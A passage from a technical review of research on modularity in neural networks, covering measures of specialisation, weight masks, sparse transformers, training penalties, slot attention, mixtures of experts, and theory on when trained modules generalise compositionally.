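exchange from *B* to *C* = Σ P(*b*) P(*c* | do(*B* = *b*)) log₂ [P(*c* | do(*B* = *b*)) / P(*c*)]

The "do" marks a value that the researchers set rather than observe. Setting the duck counter to five does not affect the shadow counter, so the exchange is zero, as it should be. If *C* copies *B*, and *B* is on half the time, the exchange is one bit.

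The formula can still miss a connection because it averages over all the pictures. Suppose *A* is an input that is on half the time, and *C* is active exactly when *A* and *B* differ. Changing *B* then changes *C* on every picture, but *C* is active half the time whichever value the researchers force on *B*. If P(*c*) comes from the same forced runs, the exchange is zero. Comparing *C*'s responses picture by picture would reveal the connection.

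The project's members presented the measure as an intuition and had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. They were unsure which values to force on *B* and how to treat parts that span several layers. One suggestion for turning the measure into a modularity score was to find the split of the network with the least exchange between its halves, then divide the average exchange over all possible splits by that minimum. Checking every split of a real network would take far too much computation, but sampling them might be enough.

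### Weight masks

A more direct test is to pick one part of a network's task and find out which weights the network needs for it. Csordás and colleagues trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). They trained the mask to preserve performance on the chosen part of the task, with a penalty that favored removing all other weights. The surviving weights are the module for that part. Removing only those weights then shows whether the network can still do the other parts without them.

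The addition and multiplication network passed the test for specialisation. To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A network with one reusable adder should need the same weights for both sums. But when they removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on it fell to 20% in a simple feedforward network and 2% in a recurrent one, which processes its input over several steps. Accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94% and 100% respectively, so the networks had learned addition separately for each pair.

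Sharing depended more on where the numbers came in and went out than on what the network did with them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending data from different places to one shared module is hard to learn because the same weights have to move the data and transform it. This counts against Pochinkov's hope that a network would reuse its machinery for rectangles to process red rectangles.

They found the same lack of reuse in a language task, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. After the network had learned from the full range of commands, they trained a mask on a subset that included "jump" alone but not in combinations. The mask removed almost half the output weights for the action "jump", and the network could no longer handle the combinations reliably. It had been using separate weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule.

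Masks are limited as a way to find concepts because the researcher has to choose the job, so a mask can only test for a module that someone already suspects. Training a mask is also a kind of learning. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that masks can find well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights, though those in trained networks performed much better.

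### How much separation produces specialisation?

Béna and Goodman also tested whether structural modularity produces functional modularity. Their larger study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), used two small recurrent modules, each of which received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The task is well suited to a division of labour because, ideally, each module reads its own digit and sends the other a single bit, "odd" or "even".

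Every unit connects to all the others in its own module, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules exists. The share of connections that stay inside a module is then 1/(1 + *p*), and chance would give one half, so

*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − ½ = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

The maximum for two equal modules is 0.5, when nothing connects them.

To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman trained a probe to read each digit from one module's activity, then rescaled its accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. A module's score is the difference between the rescaled accuracies for the two digits. If the probe reads a module's own digit perfectly and the other digit correctly 55% of the time, the score is 0.5. They also switched off whole modules, and measured how similar a module's activity stayed when only one digit changed. All three measures showed the same trend.

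Specialisation was weak even when *Q* was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. With 25 units per module, a *Q* of 0.4 means that about 69 of the 625 possible connections from each module to the other are present. By ordinary standards, such a network would count as highly modular. In the 2021 version, with 100 units per module, two of the three measures started to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained. At 0.35, there was little or no specialisation.

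The modules also didn't specialise when the two digits were often the same, because each digit already carried much information about the other. Béna and Goodman compare this to horses usually appearing against green backgrounds, and the same kind of correlation makes disentanglement difficult. When both modules received both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Specialisation also changed during a run, dropping as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate.

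These are toy networks, and the measures look only at the two modules the designers built, so they could miss specialised groups of units that span both. In some versions, one module made all the decisions while the other supplied information, which is arguably also a division of labour but scores low because the deciding module reads both digits. Still, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, warn that separate modules don't reliably develop separate roles. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes a similar point about forcing a network's weights into clusters, which lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

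### A module need not be a human concept

Even a part with a clear job may not do it the way people would. Csordás and colleagues used masks to remove the weights that an image classifier needed only for aeroplanes. The classifier then mistook many aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. This suggests that the remaining weights relied partly on blue backgrounds. The removed weights, which a person would call the aeroplane module, may have distinguished aeroplanes from other things on blue backgrounds without representing what people mean by an aeroplane.

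A high modularity score therefore doesn't show that a module is a human concept, and a better way of scoring modularity wouldn't change this. For example, a classifier for Pochinkov's red rectangles and blue circles could have one part that detects red, another that detects blue, and no connections between them. *Q* would be high, the interventional measure would detect no exchange between the parts, and masks would show that each class depends on its own part. But the classifier would still call a blue rectangle a circle, because it detects only color.

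## What makes training produce modules?

Animals have separate hearts and livers, but networks produced by simulated evolution usually have every part connected to every other. Biologists have proposed several explanations for this difference, and machine-learning researchers have turned some of them into training methods. The explanations matter here because whatever causes a network to divide into modules also determines where the divisions fall, and so whether the modules could match human concepts.

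### Alternating between two goals

Kashtan and Alon (2005) proposed that modular systems evolve when their goals change in a modular way. In one experiment, small neural networks took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object. Kashtan and Alon evolved the networks with an algorithm that copies the best performers with random changes.

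Kashtan and Alon reported that the networks evolved to be non-modular when the goal was always to detect an object on both sides ("left and right"). Modularity, as measured by *Q*, was much higher when the goal alternated every few training cycles between "left and right" and "left or right". These networks had one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal did.

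Suppose that half of the 16 possible patterns on each side count as an object. The two goals then require different answers for 128 of the 256 possible pictures, those with an object on exactly one side. A network that had memorised the pictures would have to relearn its answers for half of them after every switch, while one with a detector for each side would only have to replace an "and" with an "or".

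The 2022 AI Safety Camp project tried to reproduce this result and mostly failed. Its networks stayed non-modular whether or not the goal alternated, across many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. The project used simpler methods of choosing parents than the original and skipped a companion experiment on logic circuits, so the replication wasn't exact. But its members argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in nature shouldn't depend on such details.

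The project's members suspected that repeated switching had favoured tangled networks tuned to that one switch, in which changing a few well-placed weights turns "and" into "or". A modular network has a more general advantage, which appears when the task changes in a way it wasn't trained on. They also admitted that their algorithm might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

They proposed drawing each goal from a large set built from the same subtasks, and never using a goal twice. The retina task is too simple for this, because two yes-or-no answers can be combined into one in only 16 ways. Four subtasks would allow 65,536. Lake and Baroni later did something similar by giving their network a new grammar in every episode. It learned to recombine words, but they tested its behaviour, not whether it contained modules. Someone also has to choose the subtasks that all the goals share.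 In the retina experiment, the modules matched human descriptions partly because people had written both goals in terms of "left" and "right".

### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson offered a rival explanation in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). They argued that networks become modular because connections have a cost and modular networks economise on them. They used almost the same retina task but kept the goal fixed. They selected one group of networks for performance alone, and another for performance and low connection costs.

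Networks selected for both performance and fewer connections evolved separate modules for the two sides, while those selected for performance alone did not. After a fixed number of generations, the networks with the connection penalty also performed significantly better overall, although the best of them did worse than the best networks selected for performance alone. When Clune and his co-authors then changed the goal once, from "and" to "or", the modular networks adapted faster. Combining the connection penalty with alternating goals made the networks even more modular.

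Changing goals may therefore strengthen modularity that begins for another reason. This idea also fits the AI Safety Camp project's account of its failed replication, because the modular networks did well at a switch between goals that they had not been trained on.

As a theory of biology, connection cost is less convincing. Wiring is expensive in a brain, but it is harder to see why signalling molecules in bacteria would be, and bacteria are modular too. The project's members found distance a more plausible factor, since cells mostly affect their neighbours. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) applied this idea to gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, in a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give every unit a position and add a cost to the training objective:

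cost = *λ* Σ *dᵢⱼ* |*wᵢⱼ*|

Here *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between units *i* and *j*, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Connecting units that exchange a lot of information incurs the smallest penalty when they are close together, so modules tend to show up as clusters in a drawing of the network. This may help people see modules without changing what the modules represent. The project's members made a similar point about organisms, whose modularity would be hard to spot if related parts were scattered around the body.

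### One weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, strictly limited the number of connections instead of penalizing them. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A model with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many units.

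They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did rely on it.

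The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections and works in much the way a person might explain the task. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, using a signal that Gao and colleagues describe as the depth of nesting. The model computes this signal by averaging an "opening bracket" detector over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 20 pieces of text therefore give the same average as one in ten, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists,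 and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

The model had learned a shortcut that matches the human concept of nesting depth on short lists. Someone who saw only ordinary examples would probably have concluded that it had learned the concept itself. The sparse circuit made the difference visible, which is useful for oversight, but sparsity did not make the model learn the human concept.

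Gao and colleagues compared circuits with human concepts by hand, for three tasks they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each task took about a day. Some units kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single connections and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

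Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

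Gao and colleagues also tried to explain a dense model with a sparse one, training the sparse model together with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar test on lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

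Finding a small circuit for each task also doesn't show that the tasks share any components. Csordás and colleagues' network had separate weights for its two sums only because it had learned addition twice.

### Making useless connections harmful

Another approach leaves the number of connections alone and adds noise. Qian and colleagues, whose two-channel networks generalised to new combinations of inputs, also looked for a way to get separate channels without building them in. They added random noise to every unit during training, with a variance that depends on the unit's activity *h*:

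variance of the noise = *σ*² |*h*|^*α*

When *α* = 0, the noise is the same size for every unit, and when *α* = 2, its typical size is a fixed percentage of the unit's activity.

Noise of the second kind makes cancelling connections unreliable. Suppose a unit receives *h* from two sources, with weights of 5 and −5, and each source has independent noise of about 10% of *h*. The signals cancel but the noise doesn't, leaving noise of about 0.7*h*. Training can reduce this error by removing both connections.

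Qian and colleagues tested this on networks trained on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Without noise, the networks mixed the four inputs in their hidden layers and separated them again before the output. Constant noise didn't prevent the mixing, but noise that grew with activity produced four separate channels. In a simple network, constant noise has the same average effect as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. That sum is the same whether the hidden units carry separate inputs or rotated mixtures of them, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping the inputs separate.

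Stronger noise produced clearer modules but less accurate answers. Qian and colleagues therefore derived a penalty that imitates the noise without the randomness:

penalty = Σ *wᵢⱼ*² *hⱼ*²

Here *hⱼ* is the activity of the sending unit and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of its connection to unit *i*. The penalty also produced modules. With enough data, these networks were more robust to noise at test time than networks with an ordinary weight penalty.

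The main difficulty is that the number of examples needed before modules appear grows exponentially with the number of factors. If *m* examples are enough for one factor, *D* factors need roughly *D* × *m*ᴰ. With *m* = 10, that is 200 examples for two factors and 40,000 for four. To learn that changing one input doesn't affect the other outputs, the network needs examples that are close together in every dimension at once. A designer who already knew the factors could avoid this problem by building the channels into the network.

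In one variation, two of the functions depended on 45-degree mixtures of two inputs. The network formed these mixtures in its first layer and kept four separate channels from there on. It could find the right axes from the training targets because each output depended on only one axis. Unlabelled data alone often can't determine these axes. All of the functions were artificial, so the study doesn't show whether the penalty would separate factors that match human concepts.

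### Clusters and competition

A designer can also assign units to groups in advance and penalise connections between the groups. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun criticise such clustering penalties and propose making groups compete for images instead.

In their method, each image activates only one group in a layer, the one with the strongest response to it. Besides the usual objective of classifying images correctly, training minimises

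average uncertainty about the group for each image − uncertainty about the group over all images

Both uncertainties are measured as entropy. With two groups, a network whose groups respond equally strongly to every image scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A network that sends every image to the same group also scores 0 − 0 = 0. To reach the minimum, 0 − 1 = −1, the network must choose one group for each image and use both groups equally often. The formula doesn't specify which images should go together.

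The table compares the methods when one layer of a small image classifier has four groups. ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 each contain photographs in 100 classes. The last column shows how much the identity of the most active group reveals about an image's class, out of a possible 2 bits.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Information about the class, ImageNet-100 (bits) |
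|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 47.8 | 0.05 |
| Clustering penalty | 57.7 | 49.0 | 0.07 |
| Competition | 57.8 | 48.9 | 0.94 |

These figures don't support Rossigneux and Haroun's claim that clustering considerably reduces accuracy. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100, only slightly more than competition did, and the differences on CIFAR-100 are within the variation between runs.

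Their other claim, that the groups don't acquire meaningful roles, is only partly right. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that was usually most active for it, then switched off one group at a time. With the clustering penalty, switching off a group in this layer lowered accuracy by 37 points on its own classes and 16 points on the others. The gap of 22 points suggests that the groups did have different roles, although a few groups had most of the classes. With competition, the gap was 11 points, about the same as for arbitrary blocks of units in the ordinary network. In the next layer, competition produced the largest gap, 18 points. The clear effects of competition were an even division of the classes among the groups and a strong link between class and group.

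Rossigneux and Haroun also compared the groups with human categories. ImageNet's classes belong to broader categories, such as dogs and vehicles. The network learned from labels for the 100 classes, but its training included no information about how to group them. Two classes from the same broad category still shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

This comparison with human concepts is broader than the ones for the other training methods, but still weak. Dogs look alike, so a group that responded to fur could do well on it. The finer divisions only partly followed the coarser ones. Of the pairs of classes that shared a group in a network with four groups, 28% also shared one in a separately trained network with eight groups. Chance would give about 14%, and splitting every group evenly in two would give about 48%. Most of the experiments changed only one layer,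 so they don't show how groups in different layers might combine into a larger concept.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The training objective may be part of the problem. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture but work very differently inside.

The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image was the output of a network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A user looked at 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring for the next round. The networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Users had no set target, and one line of breeding eventually produced an image of a skull.

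Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network to reproduce this skull. They rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers, kept its types of unit, and started from random weights. The new network learned to draw a practically identical skull.

The only input is a position, so each unit's activity can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. Both networks have units that can easily produce symmetry, such as one that computes a bell curve, so having those units wasn't enough to make the hidden layers symmetric.

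Changing one weight at a time revealed a similar contrast. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to show, but they tried to pick representative ones and published the full set.

They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms implement the same concept, as with Csordás and colleagues' two adders. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

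The trained network's disorder is unlikely to come only from looking at single units. A concept needn't correspond to a single unit, so the network might look orderly if its activity were described along different axes. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of axes and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained network's didn't.

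There is much less evidence about large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong all three times for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. These results are consistent with separate mechanisms for counting objects and animals, but they come from a handful of trials on an old model. Kumar and colleagues concede that such errors can disappear as models grow, but reply that a model could still be fractured inside, as the trained network is even though it draws its skull perfectly. This is a fair point, but it means that good performance can't count against the hypothesis, so researchers would have to test it by looking inside the models.

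The comparison also doesn't isolate why the evolved network is better organised. It grew gradually, it had no fixed target, and people chose the parents in every generation. If users preferred images whose offspring varied in interesting ways, their choices would have favoured networks with a separate control for something like a mouth. Human concepts could have entered through this selection, without anyone labelling a mouth or asking for one. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces disorder, and they expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce disorder too.

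### Depth and wiring

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent could find a well-organised skull if the network had the right shape. They first kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, reset the other weights and trained them again. Many units became symmetric, but training never recovered the original organisation.

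They then tried to find good wiring without copying it. They trained a dense network, removed one unit from each pair in the same layer with nearly identical activity, and trained the network further. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left units with clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not produce such patterns, so the choice of remaining connections mattered more than their number.

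To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass:

score = number of weights that pass / number of non-zero weights

Networks from the three standard methods scored 0 on a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Removing similar units always gave a score above 0, though the lowest scores were only 0.05 to 0.07. Better training algorithms raised the scores.

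For each picture, the score also peaked at a particular number of layers and fell rapidly when Do and colleagues added or removed up to three. More complicated pictures, judged by how poorly they compress as image files, tended to need deeper networks. But the depth predicted this way can be wrong by about six layers, more than enough to miss the peak, so a designer still has to search for the best depth.

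The score has a serious weakness as a test of organisation. A weight passes if changing it barely affects the picture, since the skull is still a skull, so the score partly measures the network's robustness. Kumar and colleagues had a stricter criterion, that changing a weight should alter one meaningful feature and leave the rest alone. The vision-language model also evaluates only the finished picture, so a high score doesn't show that any unit represents an eye or a mouth.

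All of these networks are small and fully connected, and each draws one picture. Do and colleagues left out convolutional networks and transformers because it is still unclear what a well-organised solution would look like in them.

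## Do architectures built from modules divide problems as people do?

Training penalties produce modules only some of the time, so many designers build the modules in from the start. Some assign each module a job, while others let the modules' jobs be learned during training. Designers who specify more of the division have a better chance of getting modules that match human concepts, but then most of the match comes from the designer.

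### Modules with assigned jobs

Neural module networks get the most help from people. They answer questions about pictures by assembling a separate network for each question from a stock of reusable modules. For "Is there a dog to the left of the tree?", one module looks for the tree, a second shifts attention to the area on its left, a third looks for a dog there, and a fourth turns the result into yes or no. Training determines how each module works, but people decide which modules exist and often supply the layout, the plan for connecting modules for a given question. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) describes one method that learned to produce layouts from questions paired with the correct programs. Another started from a small set of annotated programs and then improved by trial and error.

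Neural module networks handle new combinations well when they are given the correct layout, but less reliably when they also have to learn it, according to Willems and colleagues. The evidence comes partly from SQOOP, a test that asks whether two objects in a picture stand in a certain spatial relation, using 36 objects and four relations. A neural module network generalised well on SQOOP only when people supplied both the layout and how the question's words control each module, and attempts to learn either one failed.

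Even a correct layout doesn't guarantee that the "dog" module detects dogs. The layout plays the same role as the fixed rule in a neurosymbolic system, so training on answers alone can allow reasoning shortcuts.

A designer can also supply less, as in Qian and colleagues' two-channel networks, where the designer decides only which input goes to which channel and training determines what the channels compute. For the bell curve, each channel should have learned a quadratic function. They plotted the channels' outputs and found quadratic curves, so the network had learned the right function in each channel as well as the right total.

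### Interchangeable slots

A slot is a list of numbers meant to describe one thing in a picture. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to fill several slots without telling the network what the things are. Locatello also led the study that proved unsupervised disentanglement impossible without assumptions. Slot attention makes the fairly mild assumption that a picture consists of several things and that the same format can describe them all.

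An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a list of features for each location. The slots start with random values, all drawn from the same distribution, and then compete for the locations:

share of location *i* for slot *j* = exp(*Mᵢⱼ*) / Σₗ exp(*Mᵢₗ*), where *Mᵢⱼ* = *k*(*xᵢ*) · *q*(*sⱼ*) / √*D*

Here *xᵢ* holds the features of location *i*, *sⱼ* is the current content of slot *j*, *k* and *q* are learned transformations, and *D* is the length of the transformed lists. The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each location add up to 1, and one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If the sum ran over the locations instead, several slots could end up representing the same object. A learned rule then updates each slot using the average of the features, weighted by that slot's shares. The network usually repeats this process three times.

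Suppose a picture has two locations, a ball with features (3, 0) and a box with features (0, 3), and two slots that start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If we leave out the learned parts and the division by √*D*, the ball scores 1.8 with the first slot and 1.2 with the second, which gives the first slot 65% of the ball. The first slot also gets 35% of the box, so its new content is (1.94, 1.06), which is more like the ball. This slot gets 93% of the ball in the second round and more than 99.9% in the third. A small random initial difference is enough to give each object its own slot.

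To train the network, a decoder draws a picture and a mask from each slot separately, then combines them:

image = Σⱼ maskⱼ × pictureⱼ

The masks at each pixel add up to 1. This method resembles the additive decoder, but its masks also allow one object to hide another. Training only has to make the combined image match the original, so it needs no labels.

Locatello and colleagues tested the method on artificial scenes. The scores below measure how well the groups of pixels match the true objects, ignoring the background. A perfect match scores 100, and random grouping scores about 0. IODINE and MONet are earlier methods for finding objects. The last row replaces slot attention with an ordinary network that fills the slots in a fixed order.

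| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Fixed slots | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The result for slot attention on Tetrominoes leaves out one outlying run, but the method still clearly finds the objects in these scenes, and much better than the version with fixed slots does. All the slots share the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, much as processing digits separately forces a network to process a digit the same way wherever it appears.

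Finding an object is only part of having a concept of it. A slot that separates the ball from the box may still mix the ball's colour with its position, because the method doesn't rule out the rotation that prevents disentanglement. The scenes are also easy, since their objects are simple shapes, mostly of a single colour, and a method that groups nearby pixels of similar colour would already do well.

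Natural images are harder for this reason. Tian, Yang and colleagues (*ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, 2025) report that existing slot attention methods are too sensitive to low-level features and lack information about what things are. In a photograph of a zebra, colour is a poor guide to which pixels belong together. They add that the encoder can't be fine-tuned along with the slots, because reconstruction from the slots needs features that stay stable during training.

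Several successors use more information. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists versions for video that predict how pixels move or how far away they are. Predicting motion helps because the parts of an object usually move together. Another version, DINOSAUR, reconstructs features instead of the original pixels. The features come from DINO, an image network trained without labels, and they already reflect what things are, so part of the division into objects comes from DINO's training and the photographs people chose for it.

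Designers usually choose the number of slots too. Locatello and colleagues used seven for CLEVR6, whose scenes contain up to six objects. *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove the need for a fixed number, but a flexible number still doesn't determine what counts as one object. A person may treat a car as a single object when crossing the road and as a set of parts when changing a wheel. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes the goal as a set of "discrete, meaningful, and manipulable representations", but a model trained by reconstruction is rewarded for divisions that help it redraw the picture, whether or not people find them meaningful.

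### Modules that compete for work

Slots all do the same job on different objects. In other designs, each module has its own weights and is supposed to learn its own job. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) proposes such a design for things that change over time. Each module keeps its own record of the situation and has its own rule for updating it. As *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) explains, an attention mechanism scores the modules at every step and selects the few that respond most to the input, and a second mechanism passes information between modules.

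Competition between modules is meant to make each one learn a single mechanism of the world. For example, two balls in a box move independently until they collide, so a separate module could follow each ball, and the two modules could exchange information only at a collision. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* argues that competition tends to separate mechanisms in this way if independent physical processes produced the data. The broader argument for modularity relies on the same assumption about the world.

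Mixtures of experts are the version most widely used in large language models. They replace part of each layer with several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them for every piece of text:

*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the *k* experts with the highest *gᵢ*(*x*)

Here *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ*(*x*) is the weight the router gives it. The main purpose of this design is efficiency, since such models may use only 2–15% of their parameters for a given input (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*).

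Designers don't specify how the router should divide the work, and it may barely divide it at all. When the router picks an expert often, that expert gets more training, which can make the router pick it even more. The model then relies on a few experts and leaves the others undertrained, a failure known as module collapse. Designers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which keeps all the experts in use but doesn't specify what each should do.

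### Twenty thousand networks with known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether training finds the right division when one certainly exists. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers and a code *c*, which indicates one of *R* rules. It then has to compute

*y* = *α_c* *x*₁ + *β_c* *x*₂

Each rule has its own *α* and *β*. Mittal and colleagues gave their modular networks as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule.

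The researchers compared four designs. The *monolithic* one is a single large network. In the *modular* one, each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the network averages the answers, weighted by their scores. In the third design, the scores can depend only on the code *c*, so the two numbers can't affect which module the network chooses. In the fourth, the researchers assign each rule to a module, so training only has to teach each module its rule.

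Mittal and colleagues used several measures of collapse and specialisation. For equally common rules, two of them are

collapse = 1 − *R* × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(module; rule) / log *R*

The second uses mutual information, which here measures how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Both scores are 0 in the ideal case. With four rules and four modules, they distinguish failures that can look alike from outside:

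| Division of the work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per module | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module unused, one module does two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module does everything | 1 | 1 |

They trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, using several kinds of module. The design with correctly assigned modules usually performed best, both on familiar kinds of data and on larger numbers or longer sequences, and it learned faster. The ordinary modular design usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly. When there were only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better.

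The modular networks specialised more than modules chosen at random would, but far less than the correctly assigned ones. They also suffered from collapse, and both weak specialisation and collapse grew worse with more rules. Basing the choice of module on the code alone reduced both problems only slightly, even though the code identifies which rule applies. A network can therefore receive the distinction people have in mind and have a separate module for each case, yet still not divide the work that way.

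Each modular network could have represented the ideal solution but didn't learn it, so capacity can't explain the gap. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because Mittal and colleagues gave the networks unlimited data. However, they didn't tune the training settings for each design, so better settings might narrow the gap. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, likewise notes that a design can guarantee that modules combine without guaranteeing that they specialise.

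### When can training recover the true modules?

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, looked for conditions under which success at training would guarantee the right modules. They used a "teacher" network whose modules they knew. Each module is a set of weights, and each task mixes a few modules by adding their weights together:

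*W* = *z*₁*Θ*₁ + *z*₂*Θ*₂ + … + *z_M* *Θ_M*

The amounts *z* differ from task to task. A "student" network of the same design has to learn both the modules and the amounts from examples of the teacher's inputs and outputs alone.

A student can fit every training task perfectly and still fail on a new combination. Suppose a teacher has two inputs and two hidden units, and sums the units' outputs. Module A makes the units compute max(0, *x*₁) and max(0, *x*₂), while module B makes them compute max(0, −*x*₂) and max(0, −*x*₁). When a task uses both modules, the teacher adds their weights, so the units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). The teacher's output is then |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, the distance between the two inputs.

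Now suppose every training task uses either A or B alone. A student could learn module B with its two units swapped and still give the right outputs, because the order of the units doesn't affect their sum. But when the student adds the two modules, its units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₁) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₂), so its output is always 0. No other mixture of its two modules gives the right output either.

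Schug and colleagues prove that three conditions, along with some technical ones, rule out such failures:

- every module appears in at least one training task;
- the tasks connect the modules, so no group of modules appears only apart from the rest;
- the student has no more hidden units or modules than the teacher.

The example with A and B breaks the second condition. Schug and colleagues give a larger example with six modules. If the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6, the student has seen all six but may fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 connects the two groups and fixes the problem. The third condition matters because a student with too many modules could use a separate one for each task and learn nothing about what the tasks share.

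The theorem requires few tasks. Linking 20 modules in a chain takes 19 pairs, and each pair needs three suitable tasks. Perfect performance on these 57 tasks guarantees perfect performance on all of the more than one million possible sets of modules.

But the student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation. For example, it might learn A + B and A − B, which can produce all the same tasks as A and B. This is enough for the student to generalise and for a linear probe to read the true amounts *z* from it. Its individual modules may not match the teacher's, though, so a person who inspected them one by one might find only mixtures.

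The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Schug and colleagues trained hypernetworks, which are networks that generate the weights of another network, and left some combinations of modules out of training. The hypernetworks did well on the omitted combinations, but two common designs without modules did not. When each training task used only one module, the hypernetworks failed, as the theory predicted. The hypernetworks also had lower error or higher accuracy than the other designs in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had goals such as performing a certain action on the purple object in one corner of a maze.

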